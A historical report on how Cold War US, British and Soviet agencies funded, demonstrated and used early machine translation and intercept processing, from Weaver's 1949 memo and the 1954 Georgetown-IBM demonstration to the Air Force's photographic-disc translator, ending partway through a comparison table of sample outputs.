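# Machine Translation and Automated Intercept Processing in the Cold War: How Governments Adopted and Trusted Early AI

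## What were Cold War governments trying to automate?

From the late 1940s, government bodies in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paid for machines to help them read foreign text. Some of the money went into machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one language to another. Much of the rest went into signals intelligence, intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. An intercept is a message or signal captured in transit by someone other than its intended receiver, and intercept processing covers every step between its capture and the finished report.

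Five organisations recur in this history. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs American signals intelligence and started work in November 1952 with about 7,600 staff, according to NSA's *60 Years of Defending Our Nation* (2012). Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is its British counterpart and close partner. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects and analyses foreign intelligence, and in 1951 was the first American agency to show interest in machine translation. The Foreign Technology Division, an Air Force unit in Ohio, ran machine translation of Russian as a daily service from 1964. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, agreed in 1956 to administer joint government work on translation, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960).

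### One telegram, step by step

In early 1951, secure landlines did not reach most of Siberia, so the Soviet civil network used high-frequency radio to send telegrams such as a Siberian factory's request for materials from its ministry in Moscow. These telegrams were not enciphered and used a teleprinter code of five on-or-off pulses per letter. *Candle in the Dark* (Davis, 2017) reconstructs how the Armed Forces Security Agency, NSA's forerunner, handled this traffic at Arlington Hall in Virginia.

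Capture began at an intercept station with an antenna and a receiver. One Soviet radio link could carry as many as nine channels, and a rotating mechanical distributor separated them. A punch then recorded each message as holes in paper tape. About 70 percent of the traffic reached Arlington Hall on tape and the rest as printed pages.

The automated processing ended there, and some 35 people, called scanners, read the holes in the tape by eye, consulting a list of up to 3,000 key terms. They tore out about one message in five, marked it with one of seventy subject categories and threw the rest into bags for burning. Another forty or so people printed the chosen messages and typed the headings. The agency occasionally searched the burn bags for good messages discarded by mistake, and analysts complained if too much useless material got through, so it had a rough check on both kinds of error.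 Almost all the clerks who did this work were African Americans, whom the agency confined to low pay grades regardless of their education. William Jones, a scanner who had taken a Russian course on his own initiative, recalled that "we threw away what we thought wasn't any good" and that anything valuable in it was gone.

If the Siberian telegram survived, it went to a linguist, who often had to guess at letters lost to radio interference. Few messages were translated in full, and by a 1951 estimate, fewer than three in a thousand were published as translations. A single request for pipe or cable meant little, so analysts recorded the factory, the official and the supplier on cards, and over months worked out which plants answered to which ministry. The finished report might appear anywhere from several weeks to more than a year after the intercept.

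The telegram needed no decryption because nobody had enciphered it. Enciphered Soviet messages took far more work. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* describes the American attack on Soviet intelligence telegrams of the 1940s, later known as VENONA. The messages were safe as long as no one used the same page of key twice. In 1943 Army codebreakers ran the beginnings and endings of some 5,000 messages through punched-card machines to look for reuse, and found signs of it. Linguists then had to rebuild the underlying codebook group by group. Each VENONA translation took about a year of one person's work.

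VENONA shows how work was divided between machines and people. *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964) explains that a computer can carry out any analytic task, however complex, as a series of yes-or-no choices, provided someone knows a logical method for it. Snyder's worked example is counting how often each letter occurs in a text, where the method is obvious. No one could write such a method for judging whether an order for pipe pointed to a weapons plant. Translation fell somewhere between these tasks, and early researchers hoped that a dictionary and grammar rules would provide the method.

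The table shows what machines could take over at two dates. It draws on Davis, Johnson and Snyder and, for the 1960s, on a short account of collection and processing by NSA.

| Step | By 1955 | By 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Machines separated and copied teleprinter signals; people searched for signals and copied Morse | The same division of work, with better antennas |
| Recording | Punched tape for teleprinter traffic, typed pages for Morse | Some Morse operators' machines also punched a tagged tape, but the lines home were too slow to carry it all |
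| Sorting | Card machines and early computers, once clerks had keyed in the data | Large computers, still with much keying by hand |
| Decryption | Machines compared and counted; people found the way in | The same division of work, at far higher speed |
| Selection | People with lists of terms | Computers had begun to scan text for keywords |
| Translation | People | People for intercepts; machines for some Soviet technical text |
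| Analysis and report | People with card files | People with card files |

Keyword selection therefore mechanised the scanners' job by automatically picking out messages that contained listed words, names or numbers. The table makes the work look more automated than it was in one respect. Snyder noted at the end of 1963 that getting data from paper into a computer had not improved, and that "a small army" of key-punchers still did it.

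### The open stream

Most machine translation dealt instead with Soviet journals and books, which anyone could buy. In 1960 the American research groups working on Russian concentrated on physics, electronics, mathematics, chemistry and biochemistry. Unlike telegrams, which were clipped, abbreviated and often damaged, journal articles were cleanly printed in whole sentences and had titles that identified their subject.

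Machine translation and automated intercept processing both had roots in wartime codebreaking. In 1946 Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum launched American research on machine translation, suggested to the British computer builder A. D. Booth that codebreaking techniques might detect basic elements common to all languages. The two fields also shared customers, since the CIA and the armed services wanted both. But intercept processing mostly involved discarding material, while a translation bureau started with documents that someone had already judged worth reading. Even a perfect translating machine would not have helped the scanners at Arlington Hall, because their difficulties came before translation.

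The CIA told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that Soviet scientific and technical publishing totaled about 780 million words a year, of which Americans translated about 53 million, nearly all at government expense. A human translator averaged no more than 2,600 words a day. The CIA's witness said a computer could produce 3,000 to 50,000 words an hour. These figures don't account for translation quality, but the CIA had said since 1954 that it would accept a product well short of perfect if it could have one soon.

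### More paper than people

Governments tried to automate both translation and intercept processing because material seemed to be growing faster than any likely supply of linguists and analysts. The shortage was clear for intercepts. Davis reports that the United States received about 100,000 unenciphered Russian messages in November 1947 and about 1.3 million a month in 1952. In mid-1950, the unit of about 170 people working on them could keep up with only about 70 percent of those on top-priority subjects. Johnson reports that by the mid-1950s couriers were delivering 37 tons of raw traffic to NSA every month, and that in some categories more than half of it got no detailed processing. According to NSA's *Before Super-Computers*, the card machines of the day could not sort, standardise and route that much paper. NSA's *Jacob Gurin* recounts that Gurin, who founded the unit for unenciphered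 Russian in 1947, expected recorded speech to overwhelm the agency next and pushed for digitised dictionaries and voice recognition long before either was practical.

Forecasts were less reliable than the backlogs. In April 1951 managers at Arlington Hall expected at least two million Russian messages a month and calculated that they would need 350 more people. Instead, receipts fell to around 800,000 a month by 1954 and 300,000 by 1956, as the Soviets moved sensitive traffic out of reach.

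In a survey for IBM, which sold computers, the Planning Research Corporation estimated that critical intelligence needs required translating about 250 million words a month of openly published material from the Soviet bloc and China. To meet that need, the government would have had to multiply the country's pool of translators by more than fifty. The estimate comes to three billion words a year, but according to the survey's own table, the government was then acquiring less than half that amount from the Soviet Union, including material that wasn't critical. Publications from other communist countries could fill some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to have contained enough critical material to fill all of it. The survey also put the intelligence agencies' stated requirement for Russian in 1960 at 170 million words, and the amount translated at 26 million. The agencies therefore had a real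 shortfall, but the much larger projected one depended on a choice about what to count.

### Adoption and trust

This report counts a system as adopted only if an agency used it regularly in its work. Funding, buying or testing a system is not enough, because Cold War agencies often paid for machines they never used. In 1951, for example, the Navy ordered a giant data-handling computer for its codebreakers, but the government cancelled the contract in 1954 before any machine was in service.

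Overtrust means relying on a system or its output more than its demonstrated accuracy justifies. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An analyst who bases a firm conclusion on raw output (machine translation that reaches the reader without human correction) is overtrusting it if tests have shown such output to be unreliable. The analyst shows automation bias by accepting the machine's version even when a linguist's note contradicts it. Agencies can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that has earned some confidence.

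Officials were sometimes trusting a demonstration, sometimes a forecast of need, and sometimes a system's output. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian with 250 words and six rules of grammar. Trusting that demonstration meant assuming the method would extend to text nobody had prepared. A forecast, such as the two million messages a month, could be wrong even if the machine bought to handle that volume worked perfectly. Trusting a system's output meant believing that the English matched the Russian, or that the discarded messages really were worthless.

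The final stage was building intelligence from that output. Even an accurate translation of a genuine telegram can mislead. The Brownell report, a 1952 review of American communications intelligence, described analysts estimating the capacity of a whole Soviet industry from occasional fragments about shipments. The sample leaned towards Siberia, the Urals and Central Asia because central Russia had landlines. The report called the material "better than nothing" and better than any other guide then available to current Soviet economic strength, qualified praise that implied a limit on how far to rely on it.

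### Were these systems AI?

Translation was a central aim of artificial intelligence from the start. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing listed it, along with cryptography, among the tasks that might demonstrate a thinking machine's abilities. In 1960, the National Science Foundation told Congress that the final goal was to automate the translator's work completely.

Much intercept processing has a weaker claim to being called AI. Snyder lists the functions of the punched-card machines as reproducing, sorting, merging, selecting, counting and printing, and the first computers did the same things faster and with less handling. Few people then or since would call that intelligence. It is relevant to AI because the agencies had to decide how much of a skilled person's judgement to hand to a machine and how to check the result.

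### An uneven record

Outsiders can learn much more about machine translation than about intercept processing. Translation researchers had their own journal from 1954, and in 1960 a congressional committee questioned their sponsors, including the CIA, and printed the answers. Signals agencies worked in such secrecy that, according to NSA's *A Peek Behind the Scenes*, people joked that the agency's initials stood for "No Such Agency". NSA did not release Snyder's 1964 history of its computers until 2004. It released Johnson's once top-secret *American Cryptology during the Cold War* in 2007 with many passages cut, including much of the account of Soviet ciphers, and released another version in 2016 after an appeal.

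Most of what is public about NSA's machines therefore comes from the agency's employees and was cleared by its censors. These employees can be frank about failures, and Johnson often is. Still, the public has far more evidence on the quality of machine translation than on how many important messages a keyword system missed. A reader comparing the two may conclude that translation failed and intercept processing succeeded, partly because of what the censors allowed to be published.

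### Timeline

The dates up to 1962 come mainly from the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, Johnson and Snyder, and those after 1966 from two NSA sources.

- **July 1949:** Warren Weaver's memorandum "Translation" prompts research at three American universities.
- **December 1950:** The Navy's codebreakers receive ATLAS, one of the first computers in the United States.
- **November 1952:** NSA begins work.
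- **January 1954:** Georgetown University and IBM demonstrate Russian-to-English translation by computer.
- **1955:** Soviet institutes begin research on machine translation, and full-scale British research starts in London.
- **June 1960:** The House committee reports that five American agencies are sponsoring translation research.
- **1962:** NSA puts HARVEST, its main computer until 1976, into service. Keyword scanning of intercepts begins at about this time.
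- **1964:** The Foreign Technology Division starts its daily translation service.
- **1966:** The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) publishes its judgement of American machine translation.
- **December 1969:** NSA installs the first fast data link between its intercept stations and its processing centres.
- **1976:** NSA retires HARVEST and buys the first Cray-1 supercomputer.

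## How did machine translation win government money between 1949 and 1960?

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, asked Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whether a computer could translate. Weaver wrote that when he looked at a Russian article, he told himself it was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener answered that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to look promising. Two years later Weaver (1949) reproduced this objection in *Translation*, the memorandum that started American research, but still argued for machine translation.

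### Translation as codebreaking

Weaver supported the idea with a wartime story. A German mathematician who had learned Turkish in Istanbul wrote a message of about a hundred words in Turkish, replaced the special Turkish letters with plain ones and enciphered the result as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague who knew no Turkish, and did not know the message was in Turkish, returned the next day with a string of letters and said he had apparently failed. After someone divided the string into words and made small corrections, it turned out to be the original message. Wartime secrecy kept Weaver from asking for details, but he guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and patterns of letters. If such statistics worked on a language the codebreaker could not read, languages must have properties in common, and a machine might exploit them.

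The story only weakly supports machine translation, because the colleague recovered text in Turkish, a language he could not read or even recognise, and someone who knew Turkish still had to say what it meant. Hutchins (1999), a historian of machine translation, traces the error to a confusion between deciphering and translating, which is easy to make because codebreakers often do both. Translation also lacks the single right answer that a cipher has, because a Russian article has no English original to recover.

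Other parts of Weaver's memorandum have held up better. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees one word at a time cannot tell which. Weaver imagined letting the reader also see N words on either side, and asked how small N could be while still making the meaning clear in most cases. He thought N might be zero for mathematics. He believed perfect translation was almost surely impossible, but that a process could almost surely be developed with a stated percentage of error. He wanted statistical studies done first. He also hoped researchers might find a universal language underlying all others, which could serve as an intermediate step in translating between any two.

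The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in June 1952. CIA representatives attended, and Duncan Harkin of the Defense Department told the researchers that he expected his department and probably others to provide money. Léon Dostert came as a sceptic but left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. He ran Georgetown University's language institute, which trained linguists for government, and had earlier been Eisenhower's interpreter and set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He also had useful friends, including Thomas J. Watson of IBM and Allen Dulles, who would soon direct the CIA.

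### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards and fed them into an IBM 701. The machine was one of about a hundred general-purpose computers then in existence, and it produced an English sentence every six or seven seconds. The first examples, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", dealt with organic chemistry, and later ones with politics, law and military affairs.

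*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by Hutchins, gives the fullest reconstruction of the demonstration. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, chose the sentences and wrote the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The vocabulary had 250 items, limited to what the chosen sentences needed. Stems and endings were separate items, so the vocabulary covered fewer than 250 Russian words. Each item had at most two English equivalents. IBM counted more than sixty sentences and Sheridan counted two hundred. Hutchins could find 65, including some near-duplicates, and reporters had printed only twelve of the 65.

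Reporters were impressed that the operator knew no Russian, which proved that nobody was translating at the keyboard. But Garvin had already put his knowledge of Russian into the system through the dictionary and the choice of sentences, and reporters couldn't tell from watching the operator how much the result depended on it.

### One sentence through the rules

Sheridan (1955), in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701*, set out the rules as he coded them. Every dictionary entry had room for three codes. The first told the program which rule to apply, and the other two were markers for rules belonging to neighbouring entries to find. The six rules were:

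- **No number:** print the first English equivalent and keep the word order.
- **110:** if the word before carries 21, swap the two. This turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".
- **121:** look at the next entry. If it carries 221, take the first equivalent; if 222, take the second.
- **131:** look back for 23. If it is there, take the second equivalent and keep the order; if not, take the first and reverse the order.
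- **141:** look back for 241 or 242, and take the first or second equivalent accordingly.
- **151:** look ahead for 25. If it is there, take the second equivalent; if not, take the first.

One of the reporters' favourite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program split some of its words into stem and ending and worked through thirteen entries.

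| Entry | English choices | Rule | What the program found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | none | | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | 121 | 222 on the next entry | angle |
| -a | of / blank | 131 | no 23 | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | none | | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | 151 | 25 on the ending of *dlyini* | the relation |
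| -yem | by / blank | 131 | no 23 | by the relation |
| dlyin- | length | none | | length |
| -i | of / blank | 131 | no 23 | of length |
| dug- | arc | none | | arc |
| -i | of / blank | 131 | no 23 | of arc |
| k | to / for | 121 | 221 on the next entry | to |
| radyius- | radius | none | | radius |
| -u | to / blank | 131 | 23 on *k* | blank, leaving "to radius" |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

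Some of this is a sound, if crude, treatment of Russian grammar. Russian often expresses "of" and "by" through a noun's ending, and rule 131 turned that ending into an English preposition and placed it before the noun. It also avoided printing "to" twice when Russian had both a preposition and an ending. Choosing between "coal" and "angle" was easier than it looked, because the two Russian words share a stem but could be told apart by their endings, *-ya* for "coal" and *-a* for "angle".

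Other choices worked only because Garvin had fitted the codes to the examples. The program printed "the relation" because a later word had a certain ending, which has no general connection with when English needs "the". It translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on a code attached to the noun before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", which worked in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". But Russian can use the same verb to say that Vladimir is the director, and the program would have printed "appears" there too. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the program used the code on "compounds", although the subject is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

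None of the Russian sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause, and the program did not classify words as nouns, verbs or adjectives. Hutchins judges that with more vocabulary, the program could have translated other sentences with the same pattern as those in the chemistry half, such as "X is produced from Y". The general sentences, which the newspapers preferred, depended on dictionary entries made specifically for them. Georgetown later assembled a full research team, which studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

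### From press release to front page

IBM's announcement, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success". It quoted Dostert as saying the experiment had "definitely established" the feasibility of electronic translation. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact "in important functional areas of several languages". He thought translating technical literature in general might need as many as one hundred rules.

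Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. He called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the Wright brothers' first flight. The comparison acknowledged that the technology was at an early stage, but it also showed great confidence in its future, since everyone in 1954 knew how far aeroplanes had come. IBM also remarked that six rules had been enough for every word in every sentence. Garvin had picked the sentences with the rules in mind, so this was weaker evidence of the rules' power than it sounded.

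Much of the press copied the release. Kenny (1954), in the *Christian Science Monitor*, repeated Dostert's forecast word for word, along with the caveat about books, and so did the provincial Jamestown Post (1954). Reporters who asked questions at the event got more forecasts on the same timetable. Plumb (1954), on the front page of the *New York Times*, reported that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a special translating machine within three to five years. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported Dostert's estimate that machines able to read printed Russian without punched cards were possibly three to five years away.

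Some newspapers claimed more than their sources did. Ubell predicted that the machine would eventually handle text about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. Hutchins found this in no other report and suspects that Ubell made it up. The Los Angeles Times (1954) wrote that an improved device could run through the dictionaries of all languages. *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), in Chemical and Engineering News, stated in its subheading that Russian scientific works "are being translated to English" and mentioned only further down that the work was experimental.

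Some coverage was less enthusiastic. Newsweek (1954) found the machine disappointingly slow, because it had to sort through punched cards first. A week after the event, a *Christian Science Monitor* editorial pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words. Most reporters mentioned the 250 words and six rules, so the public knew the experiment was small. But few people could have known how closely its parts had been fitted together, and without knowing that, readers would naturally suppose that the system mainly needed a bigger dictionary. Few reporters picked up the best hint of trouble in IBM's release, which was that even this fragment of two languages had taken two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

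Dostert's forecast was for 1957 to 1959. In June 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics recorded that no systems were operational and that the only optimistic estimate was for some time in 1961.

The demonstration probably influenced who received the CIA's money more than it persuaded the agency to fund machine translation. The CIA had been interested since 1951 and was already reviewing proposals from Georgetown, MIT and elsewhere. Hutchins describes its funding of Georgetown as the immediate result of the demonstration, but the grant records suggest a slower and more limited effect. Georgetown received its first grant in June 1956, nearly two and a half years after the event. The grant was $100,000, of which the CIA supplied $65,000 through the National Science Foundation. The Air Force had already begun paying for work at Harvard in 1954, and the Foundation had given MIT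 $18,700 that October.

### Each side cites the other

Dmitri Panov, director of the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, was among those who took notice. He visited IBM's headquarters in early 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. His survey of the field that October led the KGB to support research at Moscow's Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology. Hutchins dates the start of work there to late 1954, slightly earlier than the House committee did, and the first computer trials to late 1955. Two Soviet articles in 1955 explained the American experiment to Russian readers, including its six rules and the sentence about angles.

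By 1956 the institute had its own small system for translating English into Russian, with a dictionary of 952 English and 1,073 Russian words. Like Garvin's, it chose meanings by checking neighbouring words. But its designers kept the dictionary separate from the rules and labelled words with their part of speech, so they could add new subjects without starting again. That year Soviet specialists reviewed the Georgetown experiment in a linguistics journal and announced that they had already surpassed it.

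American witnesses then used the Soviet effort as an argument for their own. The CIA's witness told the House committee in 1960 that the Soviet programme considerably exceeded the American one in scope and size. Dostert estimated that it had between 700 and 1,000 specialists working on about fifty languages, and said the system was "operative" for some of them. He also proposed a national academy of language sciences with 300 to 500 staff and a budget of about $15 million a year, about seven times what all federal agencies were then spending on machine translation. The committee thought the proposal had "considerable merit".

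There was much less evidence of what Soviet machines could do. The committee's survey described the Soviet work as largely theoretical, with very few computer experiments in the published literature, and the CIA's witness conceded that Soviet researchers were short of computer time. Skansi, Mršić and Skelac (2019) conclude in *A Lost Croatian Cybernetic Machine Translation Program* that Soviet results in the late 1950s were poor and that nobody had yet shown a working system. The American witnesses compared numbers of institutes and staff, which measured Soviet commitment but gave little evidence of achievement.

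Two researchers in Yugoslavia made the same argument. In 1959, Bulcsu Laszlo and Svetozar Petrović, members of an underfunded group in Zagreb, wrote that other countries treated this research as mainly a top-priority military effort. Skansi and colleagues think the two were probably appealing to politicians. The group had no computer, and it never built a prototype because it lacked federal money.

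### The case put to Congress

The House committee held four days of hearings in 1960. It drew its main witnesses from the agencies that paid for the research and the contractors who carried it out. Paul Borel of the CIA gave seven reasons for the programme:

1. Foreign publications would increase faster than the government could obtain competent translations.
2. Contract translators varied in quality, while a machine's output was uniform.
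3. Machines were faster, even if people had to correct their output.
4. More translations would become available, and this would create new demand for them.
5. American scientists would be better informed, and so better able to judge developments in the Soviet bloc and China.
6. Translation out of English would let the United States sell cheap publications in poorer countries, where the communist states had the market almost to themselves.
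7. The research would help with storing and retrieving information of all kinds.

The second reason treats uniformity as if it implied accuracy. Borel said that uniform output offered the prospect of a "uniformly more accurate product", but a machine can make the same mistakes every time. The fourth reason is hard to reconcile with the first, because if supply creates its own demand, the amount people will read when translation is plentiful is a poor measure of what they need.

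The third reason depended on post-editing, the correction of machine translation by someone who knows the source language. Burton Adkinson of the National Science Foundation had seen "no convincing evidence" that such partial automation improved on human translation. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards expected a conscientious post-editor to work no faster than a translator. Dostert replied that every translation service he had known also revised its human translations, so the need for revision did not make machine output worthless. He was right, but his reply did not settle whether revising the machine's English took less time than translating from scratch.

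Another CIA witness, John Bagnall, weakened the first reason. He explained that most of the 780 million words a year of Soviet scientific writing were in books, which ordinarily repeated what had already appeared in journals. Most of the literature went untranslated, but Russian-reading staff across government agencies already scanned virtually all that was available.

The CIA withstood sceptics mainly because it wanted a usable product, not a perfect one. Victor Yngve, who led the MIT group, doubted that machines could reach 50 percent accuracy. He said even 95 percent might be no good if the missing 5 percent was the important new material. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard warned that a program could produce smooth English by always printing the most likely meaning, and that readers would assume a smooth sentence was a correct one. Both objections are serious, but an agency that wanted only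 a rough guide to a document's contents could accept them and carry on.

No one had settled what "usable" meant. The Army wanted 90 to 95 percent of whole sentences to convey the intended idea without editing. Gilbert King of IBM thought that he, as a scientist, could use output somewhat better than the machine then produced. Robert Samson, who spoke for the Air Force's research centre at Rome, New York, said that readers would do their own post-editing and that there was no objective measure of translation quality. Adkinson had called for output quality and the effort of correcting it to be evaluated before anyone drew conclusions. Eleven years after Weaver proposed stated error rates, the sponsors still had no way to tell whether a system met their needs.

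The committee concluded that the research was "a must". It admitted that there was too little data to assess the value of a limited service with post-editing, and gave this as a reason to start one, so that users could comment. This was a sensible case for a small trial, but the committee also declared that the country would soon need a national centre for machine translation, which assumed that the trial would succeed.

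### Fifty times the translators

To stress the need, the committee printed a summary of the Planning Research Corporation's survey, which called for more than fifty times as many translators. IBM, the main supplier, had commissioned the survey and was also building the Air Force's translating machine. Its two contracts came to $1.77 million, more than half of the roughly $3 million the Air Force listed for the field.

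The survey's figures for Russian form a chain:

| Russian material | Million words a year | Share of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 1958–59 | 27,675 | |
| Acquired by the US government, 1958–59 | 1,286 | 5% |
| Required by intelligence agencies, 1960 | 170 | 13% |
| Translated, 1960 | 26 | 15% |

By these figures, the agencies needed about six and a half times as much translation as was then being done, far less than fifty times.

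The larger multiple came from the survey's separate figure for critical material, three billion words a year. The survey called this a "more moderate criterion", yet it was almost eighteen times what the agencies said they required in Russian. The survey's explanation was that the agencies asked for little because they knew how little their translators could handle. This is plausible, since people stop requesting what they never receive, but it does not show how much more the agencies would have wanted, and the summary does not explain how the larger figure was derived.

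Even the base figure for "over 50 times" is unclear. Three billion is about 115 times the 26 million words in the table but 57 times the CIA's 53 million, so the base seems to be close to the CIA's figure. With either base, the conclusion depended on replacing the agencies' stated requirement with the larger, unexplained one. The total for Soviet publishing made the problem look enormous but was not used in the calculation.

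Nobody at the hearings seems to have challenged the estimate, although Adkinson came close. He did not expect agencies to translate everything even with machines, because scientists, engineers and administrators were "having enough trouble now reading". ALPAC, the committee that reviewed the field in 1966, found no shortage of translators.

### Who paid

The table compares spending up to the hearings with the totals that ALPAC later compiled in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*.

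| Sponsor | To fiscal 1960, per the House committee | To fiscal 1965, per the National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $4.80 million | $9.61 million |
| National Science Foundation | $1.39 million | $6.59 million |
| CIA | $0.49 million | $1.31 million |
| Army | $0.28 million | $1.32 million |
| Navy | $0.10 million | $0.97 million |
| Total | $7.06 million | $19.81 million |

The Air Force had supplied about two-thirds of the money by 1960. The CIA, which had made the fullest case to Congress, spent comparatively little, though its figure in the later column excludes $305,000 that it sent to Georgetown through the Foundation. At the time of the hearings, the agency proposed $922,000 for the following year, compared with $177,000 for the current one. The National Academies list a single CIA grant of $439,000 to Georgetown for that following year.

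ALPAC rounded its total to $20 million, but warned that the sum depended on how it counted related computing work and the running costs of the Air Force translation service. The Navy's spending up to 1960, for example, was $100,000 in one of the House committee's tables and $416,600 in another, apparently because the second included work on computer memories and print readers.

Hutchins (1996) estimates in *ALPAC* that American research on machine translation proper cost nearer $12 million to $13 million. He excludes $1.36 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not regard as directly related, and about $200,000 for conferences, British research and ALPAC itself. His largest deduction is for equipment, which he thinks may have taken up to two-thirds of the Air Force's money. Deducting the full two-thirds would bring the total just below $12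 million, so his estimate depends mainly on a judgement about Air Force contracts for which ALPAC gave no breakdown. His figure better reflects the money available to linguists and programmers. The $20 million is closer to what the government spent trying to build a translating machine, since the Air Force was paying for equipment as well as research.

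## How did the first translating machines in service work, and how good was their output?

The Air Force put much of its translation money into a machine that Gilbert King designed around a photographic dictionary. The machine, officially named AN/GSQ-16, came in two versions, the Mark I and the Mark II. In *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I*, Shiner (1958) explained that a useful translator needed nearly the whole Russian vocabulary, because rare technical words often carry the new idea in a sentence, and that storing so many words on magnetic tape was expensive. The Air Force therefore wanted a huge, cheap dictionary first and left most of the grammar for later. Shiner expected engineers to use the rough English for triage, scanning and discarding a hundred documents to find the one worth translating properly.

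### A dictionary on a glass disc

The dictionary was a glass disc ten inches across. It had 700 circular tracks in a ring about a third of an inch wide, and each track held about 250 entries as microscopic black and clear squares. IBM's *Final Report on Computer Set AN/GSQ-16 (XW-1)* (1959) describes how the Mark I used it:

1. A typist who needed to know only the Russian alphabet copied the text on a keyboard that punched it into paper tape.
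2. The machine turned each letter into six ones and zeros, so that a Russian word became a long binary number. The entries on the disc stood in numerical order, and comparing the numbers told the machine which way to search.
3. A beam of light jumped from track to track until it had gone just too far. It then held still while the spinning disc carried every entry on that track past it. The search took about a thirtieth of a second.
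4. The machine took the longest entry that matched, so it would find "time constant" before it settled for "time".
5. It printed the English, dropped the Russian letters it had matched and began again with the next ones. If it found no match, it spelled the Russian word in Roman letters and printed it in red, which showed the dictionary's compilers what to add.

Shiner planned to store every form of every Russian word as a separate entry so that the machine would never have to split off an ending. But a disc with 700 tracks of 250 entries each could hold only 175,000. *The Photoscopic Language Translator* (Macdonald, 1960) reports that by 1960 the compilers had 55,000 stems, equivalent to about half a million words as they appear in text. To fit all of these on one disc, the compilers would have had to list stems and endings separately.

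The Mark I, which had been turning *Pravda* into rough English since June 1959, used very little grammar. IBM also tried the method on French, and one sentence of a mathematics text came out as "Later we/us will specify what we/us hear/mean signify". The slashes separate alternatives that the machine left the reader to choose between. A simple rule of grammar could have removed "us", since the French word stood before its verb as the subject. Choosing between "hear" and "mean" required some grasp of what the author was talking about.

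IBM planned a sentence analyser to improve on this, and believed that the Mark II alone would handle all the government's known translation needs. The Mark II went into full service at the Foreign Technology Division in February 1964. According to *Machine-aided translation*, a later IBM company history, the machine's disc held 170,000 words and it translated a page in ten seconds. The division's output was slower. It averaged 7,569 words an hour in the summer of 1964, or about two a second, according to the National Academy of Sciences' ALPAC report, *Language and Machines* (1966). Running thirteen hours a day, the machine still met the Air Force's target of 100,000 words.

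### Georgetown's grammar

Léon Dostert's team at Georgetown used general-purpose computers and put much more work into grammar. Ross Macdonald's *General Report, 1952-1963* (1963) describes the stages. The program looked up each word and used its ending to work out its grammatical form. It dealt with idioms, grouped words into phrases, and then looked for the subject and predicate. After that it chose among English meanings, formed the English verbs and nouns, inserted "a" and "the", and rearranged the words.

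The team built the dictionary and rules mainly from real scientific articles. They ran a text, studied the mistakes, changed the program and ran it again. Lawson (1989) defended this approach in *Practice makes less imperfect*, arguing that only large quantities of normal text make a system reflect what its customers need. Peter Toma, who later created SYSTRAN, wrote the early programs that first produced long stretches of continuous English.

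The CIA stopped paying in March 1963, and the Atomic Energy Commission and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, took over as sponsors. The system went into use at the commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and at Euratom's in Ispra, Italy.

Dostert (1963), in *Machine Translation and Automatic Language Data Processing*, printed several pages of raw output beside a lightly edited version. The text was a popular Russian book on cybernetics, and the program had already been improved once on it. The passage began "By by one from the first practical applications", which the editor changed to "One of the first practical applications". The program had translated a Russian ending as "by" where English uses no preposition. Further on, "in another tongue" appeared as "in by friend a tongue". The Russian form *drugom* can mean either "other" or "by a friend", but after this preposition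 it can only mean "other", so better grammar rules could have prevented the mistake.

Dostert judged the output by a standard he took from Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards. A translation was good enough if a scientist could use it to repeat the experiment in the original paper and get the same results. He thought the sample met this standard, but the text he had chosen was a general explanation of how computers translate. It described no experiment, so nobody could test the translation this way.

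### One article through three programs

ALPAC's report allows a fairer comparison because it prints several programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology, all made after November 1964. The table compares the two systems in service with one from Bunker-Ramo, a company that was still doing research. Words in capitals are Russian words that a program left untranslated.

| Meaning | Foreign Technology Division | Ispra (Georgetown system) | Bunker-Ramo |
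|---|---|---|---|
| below the earth's radiation belts | lower than radiation belts of earth | of below radiation belts of ground | of lower/below than radiation belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil |
| guinea pigs | guinea pig | the maritime piglets | guinea pigs |
| onion | onion/bow | LUK | onion/bow |
| cells of different tissues | cages of different fabrics | the cells of the different tissues | cells of various different tissues/cloth |
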